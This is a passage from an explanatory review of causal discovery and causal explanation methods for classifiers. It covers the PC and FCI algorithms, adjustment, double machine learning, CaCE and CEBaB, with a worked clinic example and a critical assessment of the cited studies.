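The methods in the last two sections require a causal graph as input. Causal discovery instead tries to learn the graph from data, often data collected for other purposes. A single correlation between two variables is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction, so it can't identify the graph. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can rule out most graphs, but often more than one remains.

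### How independence narrows down the graphs

In the clinic's data, stained fingers (F), disease (Y) and cough (C) are all correlated. But the correlation between fingers and cough disappears if we look at ill and healthy people separately, because the chance of a cough depends only on whether a person is ill. Fingers and cough are therefore conditionally independent given the disease. No other pair is independent, whether or not we condition on the third variable.

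There are 25 ways to draw arrows among three variables without creating a cycle, and only three of them imply exactly this pattern. An arrow between fingers and cough would normally keep the two correlated among the ill. If fingers and cough both caused the disease, they would be uncorrelated in the whole population but become correlated among the ill, as the two unrelated diseases do among hospital patients. The three remaining graphs are Markov equivalent, so no test of independence can tell them apart. The true graph, in which smoking is hidden, fits the data equally well.

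| Graph | What it means | Illness among people with stained fingers, now and if nobody's fingers had been stained |
|---|---|---|
| F → Y → C | stains cause the disease, which causes the cough | 34%, then 16% |
| F ← Y → C | the disease causes both signs | 34%, then 34% |
| F ← Y ← C | coughing causes the disease, which causes stains | 34%, then 34% |
| F ← S → Y → C, with S hidden | smoking causes stains and disease | 34%, then 34% |

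A clinic can't learn from these records whether to hand out soap, even if it collects a million more of them.

Getting even this far takes assumptions. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, give the standard definitions:

- The causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that it does not itself affect. Once we know whether a person is ill, her fingers and her smoking tell us nothing more about her cough.
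- Faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from the graph through the Markov condition, so none is a coincidence.
- Causal sufficiency: the data include every common cause of any two recorded variables.

Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel out. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pills and clots would be uncorrelated, and anyone assuming faithfulness would conclude that the pills have no effect on clots. Exact cancellation is presumably rare, but near-cancellation is more of a worry because a very weak correlation looks the same as none in a sample of ordinary size. Causal sufficiency fails in the clinic's data because the clinic never asked about smoking.

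### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on all three assumptions and runs the tests in a fixed order. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* (2023), sets out its two rules for adding arrowheads, which are steps 3 and 4 here.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given one other variable, then given two others, and so on. Note which variables made them independent.
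3. Look for three variables A – B – C with no line between A and C. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, draw A → B ← C. This pattern is a v-structure.
4. If A → B – C and there is no line between A and C, draw B → C. An arrow in the other direction would create a v-structure that step 3 would already have found.

With fingers, disease and cough, step 2 removes only the line between fingers and cough, because those two are independent given the disease. That means there is no v-structure, so step 4 adds no arrowheads. The result is F – Y – C, which represents the first three graphs in the table. The true graph isn't one of them, because the algorithm assumes that no common cause, such as smoking, is missing from the data.

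Suppose the clinic now asks about smoking. Once smoking is known, stained fingers give no further information about the disease, so we can remove the line between them. We can also remove two other lines, which leaves F – S – Y – C. This cuts the 543 possible graphs to four and shows that stains don't cause the disease directly. But one of the four is F → S → Y → C, in which stained fingers make people take up smoking. If that graph were true, preventing stains would still reduce illness among people who now have them from 34% to 16%. Nobody would believe that graph, but only because of what we know about people and cigarettes. If we add the fact that neither stains nor illness makes people start smoking, only the true graph remains.

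Sometimes the data do show the direction of causation. Suppose the clinic also records who has worked with asbestos (A), which in this population causes the disease and is unrelated to smoking. Smoking and asbestos are uncorrelated overall, but among people with the disease, those who never smoked are more likely to have worked with asbestos. Step 3 therefore gives S → Y ← A. Step 4 gives Y → C, so the records alone now show that the disease causes the cough. They still don't show whether smoking causes stains or the reverse.

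### Hidden common causes and FCI

Adding the same variable, asbestos, can make the result worse if smoking is missing from the data. Stained fingers, like smoking, are uncorrelated with asbestos overall but correlated with it among the ill, so PC will draw F → Y ← A. In that graph, stains cause the disease, which is a more definite conclusion than PC reached without asbestos. The independence tests are all correct, and the mistake comes entirely from assuming causal sufficiency.

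FCI (fast causal inference) drops that assumption. It begins by removing lines as PC does, but it has to try more sets of variables, because when some causes are hidden, the variables that make a pair independent may not be neighbours of either. Its arrowheads also mean less. An arrowhead at Y on the line from F means only that Y does not cause F. The output is a partial ancestral graph, which can contain the following marks:

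- X → Y: X causes Y, perhaps through other variables.
- X ↔ Y: neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause.
- X ∘→ Y: Y does not cause X, but either X causes Y or they share a hidden cause, or both.
- X ∘–∘ Y: the data leave both ends open.

When the only variables are fingers (F), disease (Y) and cough (C), FCI returns F ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ C, which is correct but nearly useless. When asbestos is added, FCI returns F ∘→ Y, whereas PC wrongly returned F → Y.

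Observational data can even establish that a hidden cause exists. Suppose the clinic doesn't ask about smoking but does record who paints fences (P), which stains the fingers. If stains caused the disease, painters would be ill more often than other people, and they aren't. If the disease caused stains, asbestos workers would have stained fingers more often, and they don't. Yet stains and disease are correlated, so something else must cause both, and FCI will draw F ↔ Y. This argument requires no knowledge of cigarettes, but it does assume faithfulness, and the clinic must happen to have recorded one variable related to stains but not disease and another related to disease but not stains.

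### Finding what drives a classifier's predictions

One can also run causal discovery on a classifier's predictions, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser do for image classifiers in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020; final version 2025). They want explanations in terms of features that people can name, such as fluid around the lung, because a single pixel rarely matters by itself. They also want a method for outside auditors, who may have only the images and predictions and no way to run the program.

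Hidden causes become a problem when predictions are explained by named features instead of pixels. The prediction is a function of the pixels, so nothing can confound that relationship. But a list of named features is almost never complete, and an omitted feature, such as the lighting, can affect both the prediction and a feature on the list. Sani and colleagues assume that the true class influences the named features, the features determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the prediction. They then run FCI on the features and the prediction together, with the single constraint that a prediction can't change what is in an image.

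Attribution methods can also give wrong results when a relevant feature is left out. Sani and colleagues illustrate this with a small model and a Shapley calculation that adjusts for the recorded features. The calculation can give one of the recorded features zero credit whenever that feature has its average value, even though its correct credit in that case is not zero.

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images containing bars, circles and triangles. A vertical bar appeared in 76% of the images with a positive label and 24% of the others. Vertical bars and a positive label made horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles made triangles more likely. The classifier combined a neural network that detects shapes with a simple formula that used only the two kinds of bar, and it was right 78% of the time. The researchers then hid the horizontal bars from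 FCI, as if nobody had thought to include them. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and drew a double-headed arrow between triangles and the prediction.

Both results are correct, and the circles explain how FCI can get the triangles right. Circles make triangles more common, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles would be correlated with it, but they are not. An ordinary measure of importance would probably have ranked triangles high, because they often appear with horizontal bars. This is a good demonstration of what the method can do, but it is one simulation, and Sani and colleagues built it to contain a clue like the circles.

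Their first test on real images used photographs of birds. They sorted species into nine groups, balanced the groups to get 3,538 photographs, and trained a neural network that classified 87% of the test images correctly. Each photograph came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which they merged into 26. Because the result of a single FCI run can vary with the sample, they ran it on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute was identified as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were identified most consistently. LIME and SHAP, applied to the same network, highlighted regions of the bird, but highlighting a wing doesn't show whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered.

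The second test used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients, and a network that was 75% accurate. The features were seven findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled datasets, the findings most consistently identified as possible causes of the prediction were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (denser patches) and effusion (fluid). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three matter clinically in pneumonia.

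The result is less reassuring given how Sani and colleagues chose the images. The 120 comparison images had reports with no findings, so none of the seven findings could occur in them. Any finding was therefore a certain sign of pneumonia in this dataset, whatever it indicates in a real hospital. Graphs from FCI can in general represent this kind of selection, but Sani and colleagues leave that part out. In both real tests, nobody knows which features the network uses, so the evidence is that the answers look sensible. Where possible, changing the feature in the image and running the network again would be a better check.

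In the clinic, FCI would identify each sign only as a possible cause of the software's prediction, because fingers, cough and prediction stay correlated with one another whatever one conditions on. Someone with access to the software could find out which signs affect its prediction with four test entries. Sani and colleagues accept that results may be weak when the data can't rule out hidden causes, and say that stronger background knowledge gives stronger conclusions.

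### Effects that need only part of the graph

Li and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with Markov equivalence by asking a narrower question. Their explanatory causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone sets one yes-or-no feature to 1 instead of 0 while holding all the others fixed:

ECE(X_i) = P(Ŷ=1 | do(X_i=1), do(others = x′)) − P(Ŷ=1 | do(X_i=0), do(others = x′)).

Their theorem is that one can compute this from ordinary records. If X_i is a direct cause of the prediction, the effect equals

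P(Ŷ=1 | X_i=1, p′) − P(Ŷ=1 | X_i=0, p′),

where p′ contains the values of the prediction's other direct causes. If X_i is not a direct cause, the effect is zero.

The proof has two parts. First, when all the direct causes of the prediction are fixed, the Markov condition makes every other feature irrelevant to it, so their value is zero. Second, observing a direct cause and setting it give the same probability, because any connection to the prediction other than its own effect would have to pass through another direct cause, which is fixed, or a hidden common cause, which causal sufficiency excludes.

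Every feature that still has a line to the prediction after step 2 of PC must be a direct cause of it, because a prediction has no effects on the features. The directions of the arrows among the features don't matter. Finding only the direct causes is much faster than learning a whole graph, and Li and colleagues cite work that has done it with a few thousand variables.

In the clinic, changing the fingers from clean to stained changes the prediction for everyone who coughs and nobody else, so the average effect is 0.375. The cough affects the prediction only for people with stained fingers, so its average effect is 0.5. Smoking would have an average effect of zero if the clinic recorded it but didn't give it to the software.

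These numbers are right because finger stains and cough are the software's only inputs. Suppose instead that the software flagged smokers who cough, and an auditor had records of finger stains, cough and predictions but not of smoking. Among people who cough, the software would flag 88% of those with stained fingers and 31% of those with clean ones. The formula would give stained fingers an effect of 57 percentage points, although their true effect is zero. FCI would identify stained fingers only as a possible cause, which is less informative but true. Li and colleagues name hidden variables as a limitation of their method.

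Faithfulness can also fail inside a classifier. If a classifier predicts positive when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present in half the cases, neither feature alone is correlated with the prediction, so PC will drop both. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by also testing combinations of features, including those PC has dropped.

Li and colleagues' evaluation is weaker than their theorem. They explained random forests trained on census, credit and mushroom data, and compared the most important features with those from other methods. In the census data, three of the top five matched the ranking by logistic regression coefficients and four matched permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature worsens a model's performance. Where the rankings differed, they argue that their own is reasonable. But agreement is a poor test of a method that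 claims to measure something better, because a method that only reproduced the other rankings would be unnecessary. They could have changed each feature in the random forests' inputs and checked whether the predictions moved by the calculated amount.

### Estimating an effect once the graph is given

For effects in the world, such as the effect of stained fingers on disease, the graph determines the calculation. If S contains the right variables, one compares like with like and averages:

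P(Y=1 | do(F=f)) = Σ_s P(Y=1 | F=f, S=s) × P(S=s).

With smoking as S, the result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both stained and clean fingers, so stains have no effect. This calculation is called adjustment. The usual test for choosing which variables to adjust for is the backdoor criterion, which requires that they include nothing F affects and that they block every path between F and Y that starts with an arrow into F.

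Adjusting for the wrong variable can be as bad as adjusting for none. Without adjustment, stained fingers seem to raise the risk of disease by 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the cough reduces that to 11, which is still wrong. It would be wrong even if stains did cause the disease, because the cough is an effect of the disease. A researcher has to know which variables are causes and which are effects, and can't avoid this by adjusting for everything available.

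When there are many variables to adjust for, a table of groups soon has empty cells, and machine learning can help. Buijsman describes double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. In its simplest form it assumes two equations:

Y = θF + g(S) + noise
F = m(S) + noise.

One model predicts the disease from S, and another predicts stained fingers from S. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the actual value, then regresses the leftover variation in disease on the leftover variation in stained fingers, using different data from those that trained the models. The slope is the effect θ. In the clinic example, the leftover variation in stained fingers would not predict the leftover variation in disease, so θ would be about zero. Buijsman cites a study of oil spills in which the same method gave chemical dispersants a negative effect on the breakdown of oil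 in less salty water and a positive effect in saltier water. In both cases, someone had to supply the causal graph before the effect could be estimated.

An estimate from a sample has sampling error, which is easy to calculate. With 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference between stained and clean fingers runs from about 13 to 23 points. With 100 patients, it runs from about 1 to 35. A larger sample narrows the interval around 18, but the causal effect of stains is still zero, so a researcher who interprets the difference as that effect will only become more confident in a wrong answer.

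Hidden common causes need a separate calculation. If a single yes-or-no factor is responsible for the whole difference, then

(share with the factor among the stained − share among the clean) × (risk with the factor − risk without it) = 0.18.

Smoking can explain the whole 18-point difference in disease risk between people with and without stained fingers, because (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.18. A gene that is 10 percentage points more common among people with stained fingers could not explain it, because the gene would have to raise the risk of disease by 180 points, and risk cannot rise by more than 100. Someone who claims that a hidden factor explains a correlation should therefore say how common the factor is in each group and how strong its effect is. This check rules out many candidates without a complete causal graph, but it doesn't prove that no such factor exists.

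### Concepts named by people

Biswas (2020), in *CHIME*, a master's thesis that must be later than its printed date because it cites work from 2022, combines human judgement, discovery and adjustment. The thesis tackles a practical problem that Sani and colleagues mostly avoided by using images that already had labels, namely where the named features come from. The procedure has four stages:

1. A program highlights the pixels to which the classifier's prediction is most sensitive.
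2. Paid workers name the object, colour, shape or part in the highlighted area.
3. Biswas combines the answers for each class and constructs a causal graph.
4. A linear regression, with adjustment for confounders in the graph, estimates the effect of each concept on the prediction.

Biswas constructs the graph in two ways. The first is a fixed template in which an object affects its colour and shape, and all three may affect the prediction. This template is a reasonable assumption, but it isn't discovered from data. The second is an algorithm that takes two variables at a time and guesses which one causes the other. It assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of Y has a similar shape for every value of X.

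That assumption is doubtful for concepts that are either present or absent. Any set of probabilities for two yes-or-no variables could arise with either one causing the other. In the simplest version of the clinic example, the chance of a cough differs by 70 percentage points between ill and healthy people, while the chance of illness differs by only 56 points between people who cough and people who don't. The rule would wrongly imply that the cough causes the disease. A method that uses only two variables also can't detect a third that explains their correlation.

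The tests used two neural networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, and 58 workers who described 275 images. In some tests, Biswas trained the networks on deliberately biased photographs of kitchen utensils. Apart from a few odd images, teaspoons, for instance, always had a yellow background and dinner cutlery a black one. For Inception V3, the template ranked yellow and black among the five strongest concepts for the right classes. But for fish slices, the method missed the olive background and picked out blue, which came from the odd images. For SqueezeNet, the template missed the black background, but the pairwise algorithm found it. These results are mildly encouraging, although a network trained on biased images hasn't necessarily learned the bias.

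The results of the other tests are weaker than the thesis suggests. Biswas searched the web for images of each class's five strongest concepts and fed them to the network. On average, the network ranked that class first 38% of the time with the template and 35% with the pairwise algorithm, and in the top two 72% and 69% of the time. But each network had only three classes, so guessing would put the class first 33% of the time and in the top two 67% of the time. Biswas also tested whether images of the strongest concepts produced the class more often than images of the weakest. They did in 57% of cases for the best combination of network and graph, and in 38% for the worst. The images may explain some of these weak results, since a search for a colour often returned charts with many colours.

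Some of the estimates are also impossible, because the presence of a concept can't raise the probability of a prediction by more than 1. Biswas reports an effect of 1.27 for dogs on the prediction "mantis", and 1.18 for the colour beige on "teaspoon". A linear regression can produce such numbers when there are many concepts and few images, so the other values in the same tables are somewhat suspect too. Asking people to name what a classifier responds to still seems like a good idea, but these tests don't show that the later stages add much to it.

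### How reliable discovery is

Even when all their assumptions hold, PC and FCI depend on many statistical tests, and an early mistake affects the later ones. For example, the correlation between stained fingers and disease is strong by medical standards, but in a sample of 100 patients, a standard test at the 5% level would miss it about 45% of the time. PC would then remove the line between the two and continue without it. Testing for independence within groups is harder still, because each group contains fewer people. Resampling, as Sani and colleagues do it, shows how much the result depends on chance, but it can't reveal an error that all the samples share, such as a missing common cause.

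Buijsman cites a proof that, for continuous variables, no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution, so choosing a test means making another assumption. In one flexible option from machine learning, a program swaps values between cases with nearly the same Z. This creates artificial cases that keep the distribution of the data but make X and Y independent given Z. The program then trains a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, X and Y are probably independent given Z.

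Other algorithms skip the tests and search for the graph with the best score, which measures how well a graph fits the data. Buijsman describes one that trains a small neural network to predict each variable from all the others. It omits the arrow from one variable to another if the network doesn't use the first to predict the second, and it forbids cycles. Such methods return a single complete graph instead of a class of equivalent ones. This is convenient, but the extra arrows come from the scoring rule, not from additional evidence.

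Buijsman gives figures for a method in which competing neural networks, each restricted to one possible causal graph, are trained to imitate the data, and another network rates the imitations. In 100 runs on the same dataset, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It found some true arrows in as many as 92 runs and others in as few as 4. Most worrying, one false arrow appeared in 95 runs, so a user who repeated the analysis to check its stability would have trusted that arrow more than most of the true ones. Buijsman adds that the method still did better than many alternatives.

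Simulated data can also make discovery look easier than it is. In the first example of the section on attribution, X1 had a variance of 1 and X2, which was X1 plus noise, had a variance of 2. If a researcher simulates a long chain of variables this way, each will vary more than its cause, and an algorithm can recover the whole order by sorting them by variance. In real data, variance depends on the units. Recording X2 in units ten times as large reduces its variance to 0.02, which reverses the sorted order without changing the causes. A high score on simulated data is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher has removed such clues.

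### Predictive models as evidence about the world

Scientists may still hope to learn from an ordinary classifier that predicts well, even though it isn't built to look for causes as discovery algorithms are. Freiesleben distinguishes between associative and causal questions about a phenomenon, and a predictive model can answer the associative ones. Suppose the clinic has a model that gives the correct probability of disease for every combination of signs. Averaging its output over the people who have stained fingers gives (219 × 0.70 + 281 × 0.06) / 500, or 34%, which is the true share of them who are ill. With only two signs one could count the cases instead, but with hundreds of features a model may be the only practical way to estimate such a figure.

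One can enter "stained" for all 1,000 people, leave their coughs unchanged, and average the model's outputs, then do the same with "clean". The averages are 30% and 19%, a difference of 11 points. Adjusting for the cough gives the same result, because both calculations compare people with the same cough. The difference is a causal effect in the world only if the model's other features happen to be the right ones to adjust for, and training a classifier doesn't ensure that they are.

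Buijsman raises the same difficulty about the more ambitious project of extracting a whole causal model from a neural network. In one version, researchers propose a small set of equations, match each variable to a part of the network, intervene on both and check that the results agree. A team applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the task of checking whether a price lies within a given range. A causal model with at most two intermediate variables matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases.

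Such a model may describe the network well without accurately describing patients, even if its variables have names like "asthma" and "death". Buijsman's main example is a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. It did so because the hospital sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* uses the same case to show how a model that performs well may fail to generalise to settings unlike its training data. A causal model extracted from this predictor would contain an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death. That arrow would accurately describe the predictor, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous.

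Adding the level of care to the inputs might help, but Buijsman thinks the problem is more fundamental, because a predictive model contains no information about how its inputs affect one another. He also points to machine-learning climate models that violate the conservation of energy, especially outside the range of their training data. A causal model extracted from one of them would violate it too. In cosmology, a network called PkANN reproduces, to within 1%, the results of physical simulations of how matter is distributed. Buijsman argues that the physics behind the simulations still provides the explanation, and that the network only produces the numbers faster.

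His criticism of predictive models is convincing. He is more generous to machine learning designed for causal inference, which he says can show how things actually came about, if all goes well. He calls a graph extracted from a predictor a starting point for tests that involve interventions. Given the error rates he reports, a graph from a discovery algorithm seems to have much the same standing. The asthma case did not need an interventional test, because it was enough to know what the hospital did with these patients when they arrived. Withholding intensive care to run one would also have been unethical.

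## Controlled experiments on images, text and training data

Experimenting on the clinic's software only requires changing a tick on a form, and the tick stands for something people care about, such as a cough. Images and texts are harder to experiment on because the classifier receives them as pixels or words, and people rarely want to know the effect of a single pixel or word. They want to know whether the classification depends on a car in the street or a complaint about the food. Researchers call such features concepts.

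No single input variable records the value of a concept, such as whether a photograph contains a car, so an experimenter can't set it directly. To remove the car, someone has to produce a new version of the photograph and fill in whatever was behind the car. Flaws in the new photograph can distort the experiment's results.

### The causal effect of a concept

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses a bicycle classifier to illustrate how correlations can produce misleading explanations. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, the classifier may still learn to recognise bicycles by their shape. Editing out the cars would then barely change its predictions, but an explanation method that relies on correlations could still give cars as a reason for the prediction "bicycle".

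Goyal and colleagues describe the process with a structural causal model:

- (C_0, …, C_k) := h(ε_C)
- I := g(C_0, …, C_k, ε_I)
- Ŷ := f(I)

The function h determines which concepts tend to occur together, g turns a combination of concepts into an image I, and the ε terms are noise. The experimenter has the classifier f and can run it at will. But g is whatever turns streets, cars and daylight into a photograph, and nobody can write that down. The causal concept effect of C_0 is the difference between two interventional expectations:

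CaCE(C_0, f) = E[f(I) | do(C_0 = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C_0 = 0)].

In the clinic, a plain comparison of people with stained fingers and people with clean fingers gives an effect on the prediction of 0.44. This is higher than the causal effect of 0.375 because people with stained fingers cough more often.

Setting a concept in this model leaves all the other concepts as they were, even those that the change would affect in reality. Suppose the clinic's software classified photographs of patients, with smoking as one of the concepts. Setting smoking to 0 would leave the stains on the fingers, so the measure would give smoking an effect of zero. The measure therefore includes only direct effects, as marginal Shapley values do. Goyal and colleagues also point out that the measure may fail for concepts that exclude each other.

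To estimate the effect without knowing g, they train a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) to imitate it. This is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image, using labels for the class and the concept. There are two ways to use it:

- Two generated images: draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's predictions.
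- One real and one generated image: encode a real image, flip the concept label, generate the altered image, and compare its prediction with that for the original.

Either way, the estimate is the average difference over many pairs.

Goyal and colleagues tested both on data they fully controlled. In one dataset, each image showed a single bar, with its direction as the class and its colour as the concept. Another contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object such as a dog pasted in a fixed place. Since they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they knew the concept's true effect on the classifier.

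| Concept | Share of images with the concept, by class | True effect | Two generated images | One real, one generated | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
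| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The first row shows why the plain comparison fails. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier that ignores colour will return "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. Pairs of generated images gave estimates close to the truth throughout. Pairs with one real image often gave estimates of half the true effect or less, perhaps because the encoder stored some of the colour in the code, where flipping the label couldn't change it. On a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, both kinds of pair gave estimates within 0.005 of the truth, while the plain comparison was 0.06 to 0.07 too high.

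Goyal and colleagues also compared their estimates with TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a concept. A TCAV score is the share of cases in which a small step in that direction raises the score for the class. The red bars in the first row got a TCAV score of 0.76, which Goyal and colleagues count as an error. However, a network with a tiny but consistent reaction to colour could correctly get both a high TCAV score and a causal effect near zero.

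Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because classifiers easily confuse these scenes. When two scenes were easy to tell apart, the classifiers did not use the pasted object, so its true effect was zero. This supports the earlier doubt about whether Biswas's networks had learned the bias in their kitchen photographs.

In all these tests, a program generated the data by colouring or pasting things, a fairly simple process for the VAE to imitate. For photographs of celebrities, nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier that predicts gender, so Goyal and colleagues compared the VAE estimates with those from StarGAN, a network that alters photographs. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the estimated effect was 0.52 with StarGAN, and 0.59 and 0.51 with the two VAE methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than the results in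 the table, because StarGAN also learned from photographs. If both networks had learned to soften a face whenever they lightened the hair, their estimates would be wrong in the same way.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE can itself confuse concepts, for instance by adding cars when it is meant to add bicycles, and that no statistical test can rule this out. They suggest two checks instead. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and on the digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a label assigned at random should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. They note that failing these checks would be a bad sign, but passing them doesn't make an estimate correct.

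### Factors found by a program

The causal concept effect requires someone to name the concepts and label the images. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, let a program find the concepts instead. Their generator g produces an image from two groups of numbers, α and β. The α numbers should affect the classifier's prediction, while the β numbers account for everything else about the image. Training looks for the generator that maximises

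I(α; Ŷ) + λ × D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, and λ sets how much weight that resemblance gets. Without D, the program could explain the classifier with images that never occur in practice. I(α; Ŷ) is the mutual information between α and the prediction Ŷ, which is how much one learns about the prediction from knowing α.

Mutual information normally measures correlation, not causal influence. In the clinic, stained fingers carry about 0.03 bits of information about the disease but have no effect on it. A causal version, called information flow, uses P(Ŷ | do(α)) in place of P(Ŷ | α). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the two are equal in their model, and the reason is simple:

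1. The prediction depends on both α and β, so P(Ŷ | α) is an average over the values of β that occur together with that α.
2. The generator draws α and β independently, so these are just the ordinary values of β.
3. Setting α from outside also leaves β with its ordinary values, so P(Ŷ | do(α)) is the same average.

Similarly, observing smoking and setting it gave the same risk of disease in the first section, because nothing in that model causes smoking. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues build this independence into the generator, whereas in the smoking example it was a claim about people. They say that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions.

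They first explained a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, using one α and seven βs. Changing α altered the strokes that distinguish the two digits and changed the prediction, while changing a β altered the thickness or slant and did not change the prediction. A heat map of important pixels can't show this difference, because the same pixels carry both the shape and the thickness of a stroke. They then used two αs and four βs to explain a network that sorts pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. Replacing an α with a random value clearly reduced the network's accuracy, while replacing a β hardly affected it.

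These results show that the training worked, which isn't trivial, but α should affect the prediction because the objective rewards that effect. The simplest example from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggests that α need not correspond to a cause in the world. When the data form a round cloud, with independent features that vary equally, any set of perpendicular directions reproduces the cloud equally well, so α depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier, they prove that α points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, so a different classifier for the same data would get a different α.

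The choice of λ also matters. Their second example is a classifier that, like the clinic's software, predicts positive only when two conditions hold. With a small λ, both αs pointed in much the same direction, towards the cases that meet both conditions. With a larger λ, their directions diverged. Two users who chose different values of λ could therefore get different "causal factors" for the same classifier and dataset.

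Suppose the clinic trained such a generator on photographs of its patients. Because smoking both stains the fingers and ages the skin, the generator might learn a single factor that controls both. Changing this factor would change the predictions of a classifier that uses only the stains, and a person looking at the images could easily conclude that the classifier also uses the skin. This could happen even with realistic images and a real intervention on the generator, because the generator has learned which appearances occur together but not what causes them.

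### Concepts that affect one another

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, December 2025) adds a causal model of the concepts themselves, which the earlier methods leave out. In this system, a structural causal model describes how the concepts affect one another, a generator turns concepts into an image, and the classifier assigns the image to a class. When someone sets one concept, the causal model updates the concepts that depend on it before the generator produces the image.

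The result is a probability of sufficiency, much like the sufficiency score in Galhotra and colleagues' LEWIS:

P(Ŷ would be ŷ′ if the concept had the value z′ | the concept has another value and Ŷ is not ŷ′).

Bjøru and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "glasses" and "gray hair". One of their classifiers judges whether a person is young. Among people it classified as young, editing the photograph to add gray hair changed the prediction in 32% of cases, while adding glasses changed it in 0.2%. The effect of gray hair was much larger for men (58%) than for women (18%). This difference would matter to anyone planning to use the classifier, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that StarGAN, which they used to edit the photographs, rendered gray hair rather poorly.

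The causal model noticeably changes the results in some cases. For one woman, the classifier still returned "young" when StarGAN made only her face older, but not when it also gave her gray hair or glasses. If the concepts are treated as independent, the probability that ageing changes her prediction is therefore zero. In the causal model, ageing makes gray hair and glasses more likely, so the probability rises to 12%. Similarly, for young women without makeup whom another classifier had judged unattractive, adding makeup changed the prediction in 35% of cases without the causal model and 41% with it, because makeup in this model also affects how the nose and eyebrows look.

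As with LEWIS, the graph and the data don't fix the exact probabilities, so Bjøru and colleagues also computed ranges over all the equations that fit. The range for makeup was narrow, at 40% to 44%, but it covers only the uncertainty about the equations. It was computed assuming that the causal graph and the generator are correct, and both are doubtful. To build the graph, Bjøru and colleagues looked for dependences in the labels and used a large language model to set most of the directions. They made age and gender independent, although the two are correlated in the data, because they thought the correlation came from how the photographs were selected. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, which they admit is debatable.

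They checked StarGAN by looking at its pictures. It represents age only as "young" or "old", which could distort the results. A person close to the boundary may come out looking younger when StarGAN changes something else, and the explanation will then attribute any resulting change in classification to the wrong concept. Some of the figures may reflect such side effects. For example, of the women judged unattractive, 14% were supposedly classified as attractive after stubble was added. The classifier may really do this, but I would want to see the pictures before accepting it.

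The comparison with TCAV again shows how much the results depend on the measure. For women judged unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of any concept, but adding them changed the prediction in 3% of cases and removing them did so in 9%. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up other features correlated with arched eyebrows. The results also differ because TCAV counts small steps in the right direction, while the probability of sufficiency counts only changes large enough to reverse the prediction.

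### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

With text, people can make the edits instead of a generator. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each worker had to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else alone. A review that praised the lobster and complained about the waiter might become one that complained about both, or one that didn't mention the lobster. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers then judged every aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement matched what the editor intended.

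The ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers, and running a classifier on the same pairs shows how much it matters to the classifier. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the star ratings.

| Change from negative to positive | Effect on human ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
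| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

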